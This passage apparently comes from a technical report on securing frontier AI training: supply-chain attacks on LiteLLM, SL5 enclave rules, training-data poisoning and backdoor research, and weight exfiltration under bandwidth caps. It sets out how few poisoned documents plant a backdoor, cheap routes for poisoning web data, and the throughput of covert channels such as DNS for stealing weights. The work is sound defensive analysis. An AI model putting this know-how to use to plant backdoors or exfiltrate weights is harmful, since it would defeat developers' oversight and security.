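The March figures come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM says that the malicious versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but that does not fit the number of downloads. The package normally had about 1,700 downloads a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute. Over PyPI's 152 minutes, the rate is

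119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute,

or a little under half the normal traffic. From this, PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations simply took the newest version.

States may be using the same methods. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group.

### Keeping altered packages out

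A project can keep out unexpected new versions with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it needs, including those that other packages bring in. The installer computes the hash of each download and rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so it does not produce a real lock file. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because its build used fixed versions. But a lock file can't protect someone who updates it while a malicious version is the newest.

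PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in, for example, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all the malicious versions in the table, but it would not have fully protected users from torchtriton, which was online for about five days.

One objection to cooldowns is that if everyone waits, nobody will discover the malware. The March attack supports this objection, because someone had to install the package before it crashed. But according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, several security companies flagged the malicious release in October within six minutes, so detection no longer depends only on victims. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes. PyPI advises users to scan for known flaws and bypass the wait when they need a fix.

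On a shared cluster, the operator can apply these checks once for all tenants by running an internal mirror, a private registry that holds only approved versions. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder puts this first in his advice to Help Net Security. An internal mirror would also have prevented the torchtriton mix-up, as long as the installer had no other source. A mirror offers little protection if it automatically copies every new release. It is a valuable target, since anyone who can add packages to it can reach every tenant. Few people should have this permission, and the operator should log every addition.

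### Build systems and stored credentials

Build instructions often refer to an outside tool by a version tag, a label that anyone with write access to the tool's repository can move to different code. A commit hash always refers to the same code. Projects that had used commit hashes for Trivy's add-on would not have run the altered code.

Isolating the stages of a build limits the damage if one of its tools is malicious. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff separated unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so a compromised scanner would no longer have access to the publishing keys. Help Net Security also reports Paulsen's advice to delete each build environment after use and to use credentials that expire within an hour.

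Trusted Publishing lets projects publish packages with short-lived credentials. The build service proves to PyPI which project it is working for, and PyPI returns a token that soon expires. A permanent key stays valid until someone revokes it, which gives an attacker time to plan; the token TeamPCP stole still worked after three weeks.

Short-lived credentials offer less protection if malware can obtain new ones. The malware in Microsoft's package copied credential files, read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes, and tried to request new tokens from Azure and GitHub. StepSecurity, one of the companies that found the malware, said nobody had confirmed whether these requests succeeded. Paulsen argues that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential". Operators should therefore limit what each token allows as well as how long it lasts. A training job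 needs to read its own data and write its own checkpoints, but it rarely needs permission to publish software or start other machines.

Tools can also leak credentials through their logs. LiteLLM believes the October attackers took the engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal system exposed to the internet. The company had seen cases in which Claude Code, a coding agent, included a user's token in a response, and a system that logs responses would store the token. An experiment tracker that records commands or environment variables creates the same risk.

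### Independent review, signatures and rebuilding

Many projects require a second person to approve each release. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October attackers got around this by using stolen GitHub tokens from one account to start the release and from another to approve it. A better rule would require the reviewer to confirm each approval by touching a physical security key, which an attacker cannot copy from a log.

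A digital signature lets users detect changes made to a package after its release. The publisher computes the package's hash and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed. PyPI also supports attestations, which are signed statements of where a release came from. In March, the attackers uploaded their versions from outside LiteLLM's normal release process. A missing attestation could have exposed those versions if LiteLLM had already been using attestations and users had checked for them.

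Signing can't detect an attacker who takes over the release process, as happened in October, because a compromised build also gets a valid signature. The details in an attestation may still reveal the attack. According to Help Net Security, the build records for the October container image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but an automatic check for the exact name would have rejected the image.

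Reproducible builds let people check a package without trusting the original build system. Someone else builds the package from the same source code on a second machine, and the two results should have the same hash. This would have exposed the October attack because, according to TecnoAndroid, the attackers left the application's code alone and added three files to the installation package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also warns about published packages that do not match their source code.

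Making two builds identical takes work, because compilers may record the time or order files differently. Large libraries for accelerators are especially difficult. Comparing the lists of files is much easier and would have been enough in this case. LiteLLM made a similar comparison after the March attack, checking 20 earlier versions against their source code.

Rebuilding does not help if the source code itself is malicious, because both builds will contain the same malicious code. Signatures and rebuilding also cannot show that a program is free of ordinary bugs, or stop someone from installing an old, genuine version with a known flaw. Neither method checks code that a program downloads later. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) lists remote code loading among the functions of the October malware, and TecnoAndroid reports that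 the malware checked for new code every hour.

### Approved code near the weights

The SL5 Standard has a stricter rule for Weight Enclaves, whose machines may run only programs on an approved list. Developers must test and sign each program before it enters an enclave. The signing requirement covers even the small programs that carry out individual calculations on the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclaves, which rules out notebooks.

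Researchers can reasonably object that approval would slow their work. If a test takes t hours and approval takes a hours, someone who works on one idea at a time can try

8 / (t + a)

ideas in an eight-hour day. With half-hour tests and no approval, that is 16 ideas. A two-hour wait for each approval would reduce it to about three. Researchers under pressure might also look for ways around the rule, for example by getting approval for a general-purpose program that runs whatever code they give it.

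Experiments can follow different rules from systems that handle protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers run code without full human review in restricted environments outside the enclaves, especially for experiments that AI models write and run. A team could try 50 ideas on small models there and submit only the best for approval. The wait for approval would then matter little for a training run that lasts weeks.

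This works less well for research that needs the protected model itself. Fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, must both be done inside a Weight Enclave. These researchers also change their code often, so they would face most of the delay. Developers could help by approving a set of flexible tools in advance, but every option in these tools gives an attacker more to exploit.

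Most university clusters hold no weights that need this level of protection, and approving every program in advance would be as impractical for them as it was for Lincoln Laboratory. They could require approval only for outside packages and let researchers change their own code freely. Packages change less often than experiments, so this would cause little delay, and it would have kept out most of the malicious releases described above.

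Even a complete list of approved programs doesn't guarantee security, because an attacker may be able to combine them. Suppose one approved operation copies part of the weights into temporary memory, and another sends the contents of that memory out as a normal result. Each is harmless by itself and has a valid signature, but an attacker who controls the server could run them in sequence to leak the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

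Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to close the gap. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, but this would need the chip maker's help. Without that help, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination, though this makes the software more complicated. They leave open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work.

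## Training data from collection to checkpoint

Even approved code can train a dangerous model if someone has tampered with the data. A large language model learns from more documents than anyone could read, and the data passes through several programs and storage systems before it reaches the accelerators.

| Stage | Main threat | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from the web or a supplier | Poisoning by someone who controls a source | A record of each file's origin |
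| Quarantine | Unscreened files slipping into internal storage | Separate storage whose only exit is through screening |
| Screening | Poison that the detector misses | Human review, and repeat scans with better detectors |
| Cleaning | Silent alteration or loss of text through a bug or tampering | Approved code, and comparison of input with output |
| Conversion to tokens (numbers that stand for short pieces of text) | An altered conversion table; token files that leak the text | Converting samples back; the same access rules as for the text |
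| Storage | Leakage to other tenants, silent alteration, loss | Permissions for each dataset, hashes, backups |
| Reading during training | Altered, missing or delayed files | Read-only access and hash checks |
| Checkpoints | Theft of the weights, tampering, loss | Encryption, signed records, several saved generations |

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, whatever its size. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. A team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

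The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. These taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. This one was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50.

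The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so over 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the effect. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

Two experiments that took less compute gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to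 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The 250-document result has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the largest model was much smaller than today's frontier models. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, without having to get them past a developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

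In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They gave each test request 32 tries and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. With the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string planted in other text. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, since the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean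 one.

The attack was much weaker when Hu and colleagues used fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, against 20.0% in a comparable run with about 500,000. Since 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model output gibberish, 250 is not a universal threshold. The 2,500-document result comes from a single training run. The dataset size also stayed the same, so the effect of the number of poisoned documents can't be separated from the effect of their share.

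Clean post-training does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced backdoors in software-engineering agents, but later reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and sometimes strengthened it.

Diluting a poisoned fine-tuning set with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), but this depends heavily on the set-up. The effect disappeared when general instructions replaced all of the clean number sequences, and it did not appear in any of three runs at one small batch size.

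The share of poison does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text, and found roughly

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poison, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under simple, smooth assumptions a should be 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and in the researchers' simplified mathematical model a can be as low as ½ or less when rare examples carry much of the information. With a = ½, the same cut would leave almost a third of the damage. This study had no trigger or hidden behaviour, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 250-document result.

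### How poison gets into a dataset

Earlier research had shown that outsiders could alter training data. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures anew, so someone who buys an expired address can replace the picture that the dataset's creators saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a well-known image dataset, at about $60 for about 40,000 images. In the same line of research, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues equate to about 0.27% of a typical training dataset.

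Wikipedia is a small part of the web, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comments would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for length, language and quality. The chance for a random page is therefore

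0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate is based on one public set of filters. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and protections against automated posting could make the true figure lower.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over another. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction tuning. Smaller models kept more of the shift, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The attacks were very different, though, because Graf and colleagues reused 40 short questions and answers, while Hu and colleagues wrote a large and varied set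 of documents to teach one specific action. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what would happen to a frontier model.

Cleaning meant to improve data quality also removes some poison. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from gibberish-style attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. They suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page over time to spot additions.

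### Quarantine, screening and human review

Under the SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automatic detectors check it for poisoned training data and other material designed to mislead a model. Data that passes may move to internal storage, while suspicious files and files that the detectors cannot process stay in quarantine until a person decides what to do with them. The standard applies this process to code, images, audio and prompts as well as training text, with stricter thresholds for riskier material.

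The standard is less clear about how much data a person must review. Its overview implies that all outside data goes through human review, but the detailed control requires this only for quarantined data and lets the developer review a sample if there is too much. Only the detailed control's requirement is practical for web-scale data.

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. It would quarantine 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about eight years. Reading a random 1% of the quarantined documents would take about a month, but the sample would include only two or three poisoned ones. The detector would miss 25 poisoned documents, probably too few for the gibberish attack, but an attacker who planted 2,500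 would still get 250 through.

Human review is much more practical for fine-tuning data. One person could read 10,000 examples in about a month, though a reviewer may not recognise a trigger that looks like ordinary text.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to invest in detection research, and to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data so that they can rescan the data when a better detector appears. If the new scan finds poisoned data after training has started, the developer also needs to know which models used it.

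### Origin records and hash manifests

An origin record should state where and when the operator obtained a file, under what licence, who approved it and which programs changed it afterwards. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records from the data's arrival to its influence on a model's weights, with automatic logging at every step, because they think occasional audits would miss too much. Logs can record which files a training job read, but not how much each file changed the weights.

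A hash manifest adds a check that the files have not changed. It lists each file with its hash, a short fingerprint also used in measured boot. Suppose a reviewer approves a medical dataset with three files, and the second contains the line "Maximum dose: 10 mg". Someone later changes this to "100 mg". The table, which uses invented and shortened hashes, shows what happens when the training job checks the files.

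| File | Hash at approval | Hash before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| part-1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| part-2 | a04b | 3f92 | Stop: the file has changed |
| part-3 | 19d7 | 19d7 | Match |

The manifest does not show who changed the file or why, and a failing disk would produce the same alarm as an attacker.

Suppose that the file already contained "100 mg" when it arrived and the reviewer missed it. The manifest would record the hash of the dangerous version, and every later check would match. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since approval, not that the approval was right.

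An intruder who can rewrite the manifest can also hide a change. To prevent this, the operator can combine the hashes h₁, h₂ and h₃ into one,

M = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃),

sign M, and keep the signing key away from the storage system. The signature then covers the complete list, so it also exposes a missing or added file.

Cleaning and conversion to tokens change the files on purpose, so each stage needs a new manifest that names the previous manifest and the version of the code used. The operator can then repeat the step on a sample and compare the results. Hashes would also protect datasets that consist of web addresses, because a replaced image would no longer match its hash. But harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images, would also make the check fail, and users would lose those images.

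### Personal and licensed data in shared storage

Sharing a storage system should not give one project access to another's data. Guo and Tomlinson point out that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA require careful records of where data came from, as well as isolation, sometimes including an air gap. A licence can be just as restrictive, for example if it allows one research group but not another to use a newspaper archive.

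Operators can set permissions for each dataset instead of for the whole store. A training job's short-lived credential should cover only the datasets its project may use. People's access should also expire, because researchers often change projects and keep their old permissions. Operators should log each access, since a job that reads an entire archive it has never used before may be a sign of theft.

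The same restrictions must apply to everything made from the data. Token files contain only numbers, but anyone with the conversion table can turn them back into text. If a project mixes medical records with public web pages, the combined dataset needs the same protection as the medical records. The trained model may need it too. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it can be difficult to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information. Removing names and other identifiers during cleaning reduces this risk, though unusual details can still identify someone.

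### Reading data during training

A training job only needs to read its data, so the operator should give it read-only access. The job should check each file's hash as it loads the file, because a single check at the start would miss later changes.

The job should also record the order in which it reads the documents. If someone later discovers poison, the team can look for a checkpoint saved before the model first saw it. This works well when the poison is in a fine-tuning set added at the end, but rarely when it is spread through the main dataset. With n documents at random positions, the first appears on average after a fraction

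1 / (n + 1)

of the run. With 250 documents, that is 0.4%, so the team would have to repeat almost all of the training.

### Checkpoints as copies of the weights

A checkpoint needs the same protection as the final model. Suppose a hypothetical model has 70 billion parameters and uses two bytes for each weight and another 12 for the training state. Each checkpoint takes up 980 GB, but a thief needs only the 140 GB of weights. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days and deletes none, it leaves 720 copies. Keeping one a day and the latest three would reduce this to about 33. Copies that researchers make for testing add to the total, and the operator should delete them on a schedule.

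Encryption protects stored checkpoints, but on ordinary accelerators, software on the server has to do the encryption, so an intruder with full control of that server could copy the weights before they are encrypted. In the SL5 design, the accelerator would encrypt checkpoints before sending them out, using keys kept in a hardware component that the server cannot access. Each project's keys also need backups, stored separately, because losing a key makes every checkpoint that depends on it useless.

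An attacker might also replace a checkpoint with an altered or older one. A signed record of each checkpoint's hash and training step lets the job detect either substitution before it resumes. Like a manifest, the record cannot reveal errors that were already in the weights when the job saved them, such as corruption from a defective chip. Testing each new checkpoint on a fixed set of examples can catch serious damage, and keeping several earlier checkpoints lets the team roll back.

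To guard against loss, the job's credential should allow it to write new checkpoints but not delete old ones, and at least one backup should be on a separate system. Guo and Tomlinson describe a faster way to recover from small failures, such as when one machine fails, in which the remaining machines recompute only the lost part of a training step. A team still needs checkpoints in case the whole cluster stops.

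### Deleting data

When a licence ends or a person asks for their data to be removed, the operator has to find every copy, including cleaned versions, token files and backups. Origin records make this much easier. If the dataset has its own encryption key, destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. This removes the data only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the data.

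None of this removes what a model has already learned. Retraining without the data is the most certain remedy, but few developers would repeat a run costing millions because of one document. Projects that expect deletion requests could keep data that may have to be deleted out of the main training run. They could use it only for fine-tuning, which is much cheaper to repeat, or not train on it at all and let the model retrieve it when answering questions.

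## Networks, outbound traffic and staff communications

Encrypting a stored checkpoint does not protect the weights while they travel between machines. Gradients, commands and results also cross a cluster's networks constantly, and staff exchange messages about them. The right protection depends on the traffic's content and volume.

| Traffic | What it carries | Main danger | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
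| Between accelerators | Gradients and parts of the model | Copying or altering the model in transit | Encryption in the chips, which also check each other's identity |
| Administrative | Commands, settings, updates and logs | A false command that switches off other protections | A separate network, and approval by two people |
| Between sites | Code, data and results | Tapping of a long cable | Two encryptors from different suppliers |
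| Outbound | Answers, results and finished models | Theft of the weights | A cap on the rate |
| Among staff | Ideas, plans and results | Loss of research methods | Limits on who learns what |

### Traffic between accelerators

Gradients need as much protection as the weights, because a spy can rebuild the weights from them. Under the simple update rule w ← w − ηg,

final weights = starting weights − η × (sum of all the averaged gradients).

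Someone who knew a model's starting weights and read every averaged gradient during training could reconstruct the trained model without opening a checkpoint. They would need to store only a running total about the size of the model, not all the traffic. Real training uses more complicated update rules than adding up gradients, but someone who knew the rule could apply it too. A tap on one cable would usually capture only part of the necessary data, because large runs split the model across many chips.

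The SL5 Standard's hardware encryption on these links has to detect changes as well as hide the contents, since an altered gradient would affect every copy of the model. Thiergart and colleagues also require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the servers that contain them. This prevents an intruder who controls a server from adding a fake accelerator to the run. Neither measure helps if a genuine accelerator runs bad code, because it would send its wrong gradients over a correctly encrypted link.

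Checking internal traffic seems practical at scale, at least for finished models. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it now signs all internal traffic carrying its models' tokens. The signatures have revealed one fault so far, which was rare and harmless. Token traffic is tiny compared with gradient traffic, so this is little evidence of how much overhead signing everything in a training run would add.

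### Administrative traffic

Administrators send very little data, but a single short command can open a firewall or give an outsider an account. Operators therefore keep these commands on a separate network with few entry points, require strong authentication at each one and record what administrators do. Tenants' jobs should have no route to this network.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes a two-party rule for access to model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says the rule also makes monitoring easier, presumably because there is less legitimate access to watch.

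The approver should also need a physical key. Otherwise, an attacker could use stolen tokens to satisfy the rule, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM.

### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

Under the SL5 Standard, all work on protected models happens on a network with no connection to any outside system. This SL5 Network can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. It contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights. All other work happens in the wider SL5 Network.

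An enclave exchanges data with the network around it, although Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too. Approved code goes in, and answers to requests come out through a controlled interface. A thief who has broken into an enclave must therefore get the weights past this interface and then past the outer air gap.

The design covers developing a model and using it inside the company, but not selling access to the public, because the SL5 Network is not allowed to contain any publicly accessible system. A developer that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need another copy of the weights in a different kind of facility, and a thief would probably attack whichever copy was easier to reach.

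An air-gapped network still needs training data, software updates and new hardware from outside, and malicious code can arrive with them. That code would have trouble sending anything back, but it could still sabotage a training run or copy data onto a drive that someone later carries out.

Researchers on an air-gapped network lose web search, public code repositories and externally hosted coding assistants. The main dispute about air gaps is how much this slows researchers down, and Anthropic has wavered on it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that in February the company was considering a small mock research environment with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May the company said initial discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed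 the first phase until the end of September.

By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It said it planned to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not publish the measurements, and it had done little work on the corresponding physical security. The plan covers only running models, which is easier than covering research and training as well. RAND's secure data centre design is limited to inference for the same reasons. The scepticism expressed in May about research and training therefore stands until Anthropic publishes something that answers it.

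### Two encryptors between sites

Links between sites run through cables that the developer can't guard along their whole length. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two dedicated encryption devices, called inline network encryptors, in a row where each link leaves a building. The devices must come from different suppliers. This setup follows a US National Security Agency principle known as the Rule of Two, and it means a spy on the cable has to defeat every one of them.

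A second device helps much less if it shares a weakness with the first. If each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Two devices of the same model would probably share the same flaw, so the chance would stay near 5%. Devices from different brands may also share a flaw, because their suppliers may buy the same chip or copy the same open-source code. Having one administrator manage the keys for both devices would also remove much of the benefit.

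Each encryptor needs validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3, the second-highest, includes protection against physical tampering. Government agencies and their contractors can get encryptors with a stricter certification, called Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that these may be preferable for developers with government help.

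Secure encryptors "fail closed": a broken one blocks all traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. When two are connected in series, a failure in either one stops the link. If each is out of service 0.1% of the time, the link is down for about 17 hours a year, compared with about nine with one encryptor. Adding a second pair in parallel would fix this but give attackers more equipment to target. The standard does not specify which arrangement is best.

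Encryption also leaves the amount and timing of traffic visible, unless the devices send dummy data to keep the rate constant. It doesn't stop an intruder at either end from reading the data before it reaches the encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state, which is one reason they do not allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves.

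### How a cap slows down theft

The size of a frontier model gives the defender an advantage. An operator can limit how fast data leaves the enclave so that copying the weights takes longer than the thief is likely to have. If the weights take up S bits, the thief can compress them by a factor c, and the cap is B bits per second, then the minimum copying time is

T = S / (cB).

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits.

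| Cap | Without compression | With fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kb/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

Fourfold compression would leave two bits per weight. That would probably damage the model, but a thief might accept a damaged copy and try to repair it with further training.

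The figures are for a thief who uses the link's full capacity the entire time, which anyone watching the traffic should notice. If staff stopped the theft after a week, a thief at 1 Mb/s would have 8% of the uncompressed weights, which is of little use. A more careful thief might use only 5% of the capacity to blend in with normal traffic, but the copy would then take about five years. Caps and monitoring therefore work much better together than alone.

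The operator can also turn the formula around and choose the cap from the time it wants:

B = S / (cT).

If a thief could compress this model fourfold, outbound traffic would have to be capped at about 63,000 bits per second to make the copying take a full year. At about four bytes per token, that cap would still allow nearly 2,000 tokens a second, enough for a research team to read the model's answers. A public service that sent 10 million tokens a second would need 320 Mb/s, and a thief could copy the uncompressed model at that speed in seven hours.

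Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways for developers to manage with less outbound traffic. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can move into the enclave. Software there can combine results and send out a summary, or remove the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model in the enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code.

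### Why hardware should enforce the cap

An intruder who gets the administrator's password or takes over the management zone can raise an outbound rate limit set in a router's software. The SL5 Standard therefore requires hardware to enforce the limit, for example through a link that physically cannot send data any faster, so that the limit holds even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the theft.

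Such a hardware cap also covers hidden channels, because it limits the total amount of data sent, whatever its format. Suppose a firewall blocks web traffic but allows DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. An attacker who owns a website can encode stolen data in the names that a program looks up. With 100 bytes in each name and 1,000 lookups a second, this channel would carry 800,000 bits per second, enough to copy the trillion-parameter model in under four months. A filter would stop this only if it detected the encoded data.

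The total must include every exit, because a thief can use several at once. If an operator has five enclaves that each hold the same model and have a 1 Mb/s cap, a thief in all five could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in 19 days. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on also calls for regular exfiltration tests. Staff could test this by trying to send a large harmless file out through every route they can find.

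A strict outbound cap can also slow incoming data. On an ordinary network connection, the receiver sends back short acknowledgements, typically about 40 bytes for every two packets of 1,500 bytes. An outbound cap of 1 Mb/s would therefore limit incoming data to about 75 Mb/s, and a 10 TB dataset would take at least 12 days to load. The one-way links in RAND's design avoid this because they need no acknowledgements, but the sender has to add redundant data in case some is lost.

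### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the third level of its own safety scale, and began limiting the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new security controls.

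The company expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights before anyone noticed very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its systems. It did not claim they were that low yet. It reported that setting limits had already made its staff better at detecting intruders, because they first had to find out what data was leaving and why. Other operators could expect the same benefit even from a generous cap.

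ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It doesn't cover states that target the company specifically or insiders who already have access to systems that process weights. The 2025 controls are therefore an early version of the SL5 idea, designed for a much weaker attacker than SL5 assumes. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case it ever needed them.

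There is little public evidence of how the controls have developed since then. Anthropic doesn't mention them in any of the changes it logged in its roadmap up to October 2026. The company leaves some details out of the public version to avoid informing attackers, which is reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't put a value for B into the formula.

### What a cap cannot protect

A cap on outbound traffic relies on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take only six and a half days to copy at 1 Mb/s, so a cap that is adequate for a company's largest model may be far too loose for a small one stored in the same enclave.

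Research methods are smaller still. A 100 kB document (800,000 bits) can explain a training method in detail, and it would take 0.8 seconds to send at 1 Mb/s. To delay it for a year, a cap would have to limit traffic to one bit every 39 seconds, which is too slow for any work. Encryption keys are even smaller, so a cap does not protect them either.

A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. A 1 Mb/s link could carry about 2.7 billion tokens of text a day, a useful amount of training data for a narrow skill. The bandwidth cap would limit distillation and legitimate use alike, so the operator has to monitor who requests what.

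### Training across several sites

Developers may want to train one model at several sites, for example because no single site has enough electricity. The sites would have to exchange gradients. A complete set of gradients for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and would take 185 days to send through a 1 Mb/s link. In ordinary training, the sites would exchange gradients at every step, so if a step took ten seconds, the link would need to carry 1.6 Tb/s.

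Raising the cap does not solve the problem. These gradients take up twice as much space as the one-byte weights, so a link fast enough to exchange them once a day would let a thief copy the model in 12 hours.

A developer could instead exchange less data by training each site's copy of the model separately for many steps, then sharing only the combined change in heavily compressed form. If training still worked with 100-fold compression, an exchange through the 1 Mb/s link would take just under two days, while copying the weights would still take 93 days. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and heavy compression discards information. Neither method is certain to work for the largest models at such long intervals.

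The SL5 Standard restricts each Weight Enclave to a single building. Anything too large for the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This can still be fast, since a courier who delivers a 2 TB drive in six hours averages 740 Mb/s. Thiergart and colleagues give what they call a speculative example, in which several sites run reinforcement learning and couriers carry gradients between them once a day. Daily exchange may suit reinforcement learning better than pre-training, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which each site can do alone. Even so, if each step took ten seconds, each site would run more than 8,000 steps between deliveries.

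Drives also bypass the cap. Anyone who can copy gradients onto a drive may also be able to copy weights, so copying should require two authorised people, and the key should travel separately from the drive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules and ask for suggestions. For now, a developer that wants this level of protection should plan to do its largest runs at one site and use the others for smaller experiments. It needs to decide this before the model exists, because the choice affects where to build and how much power to buy.

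### How research methods leak

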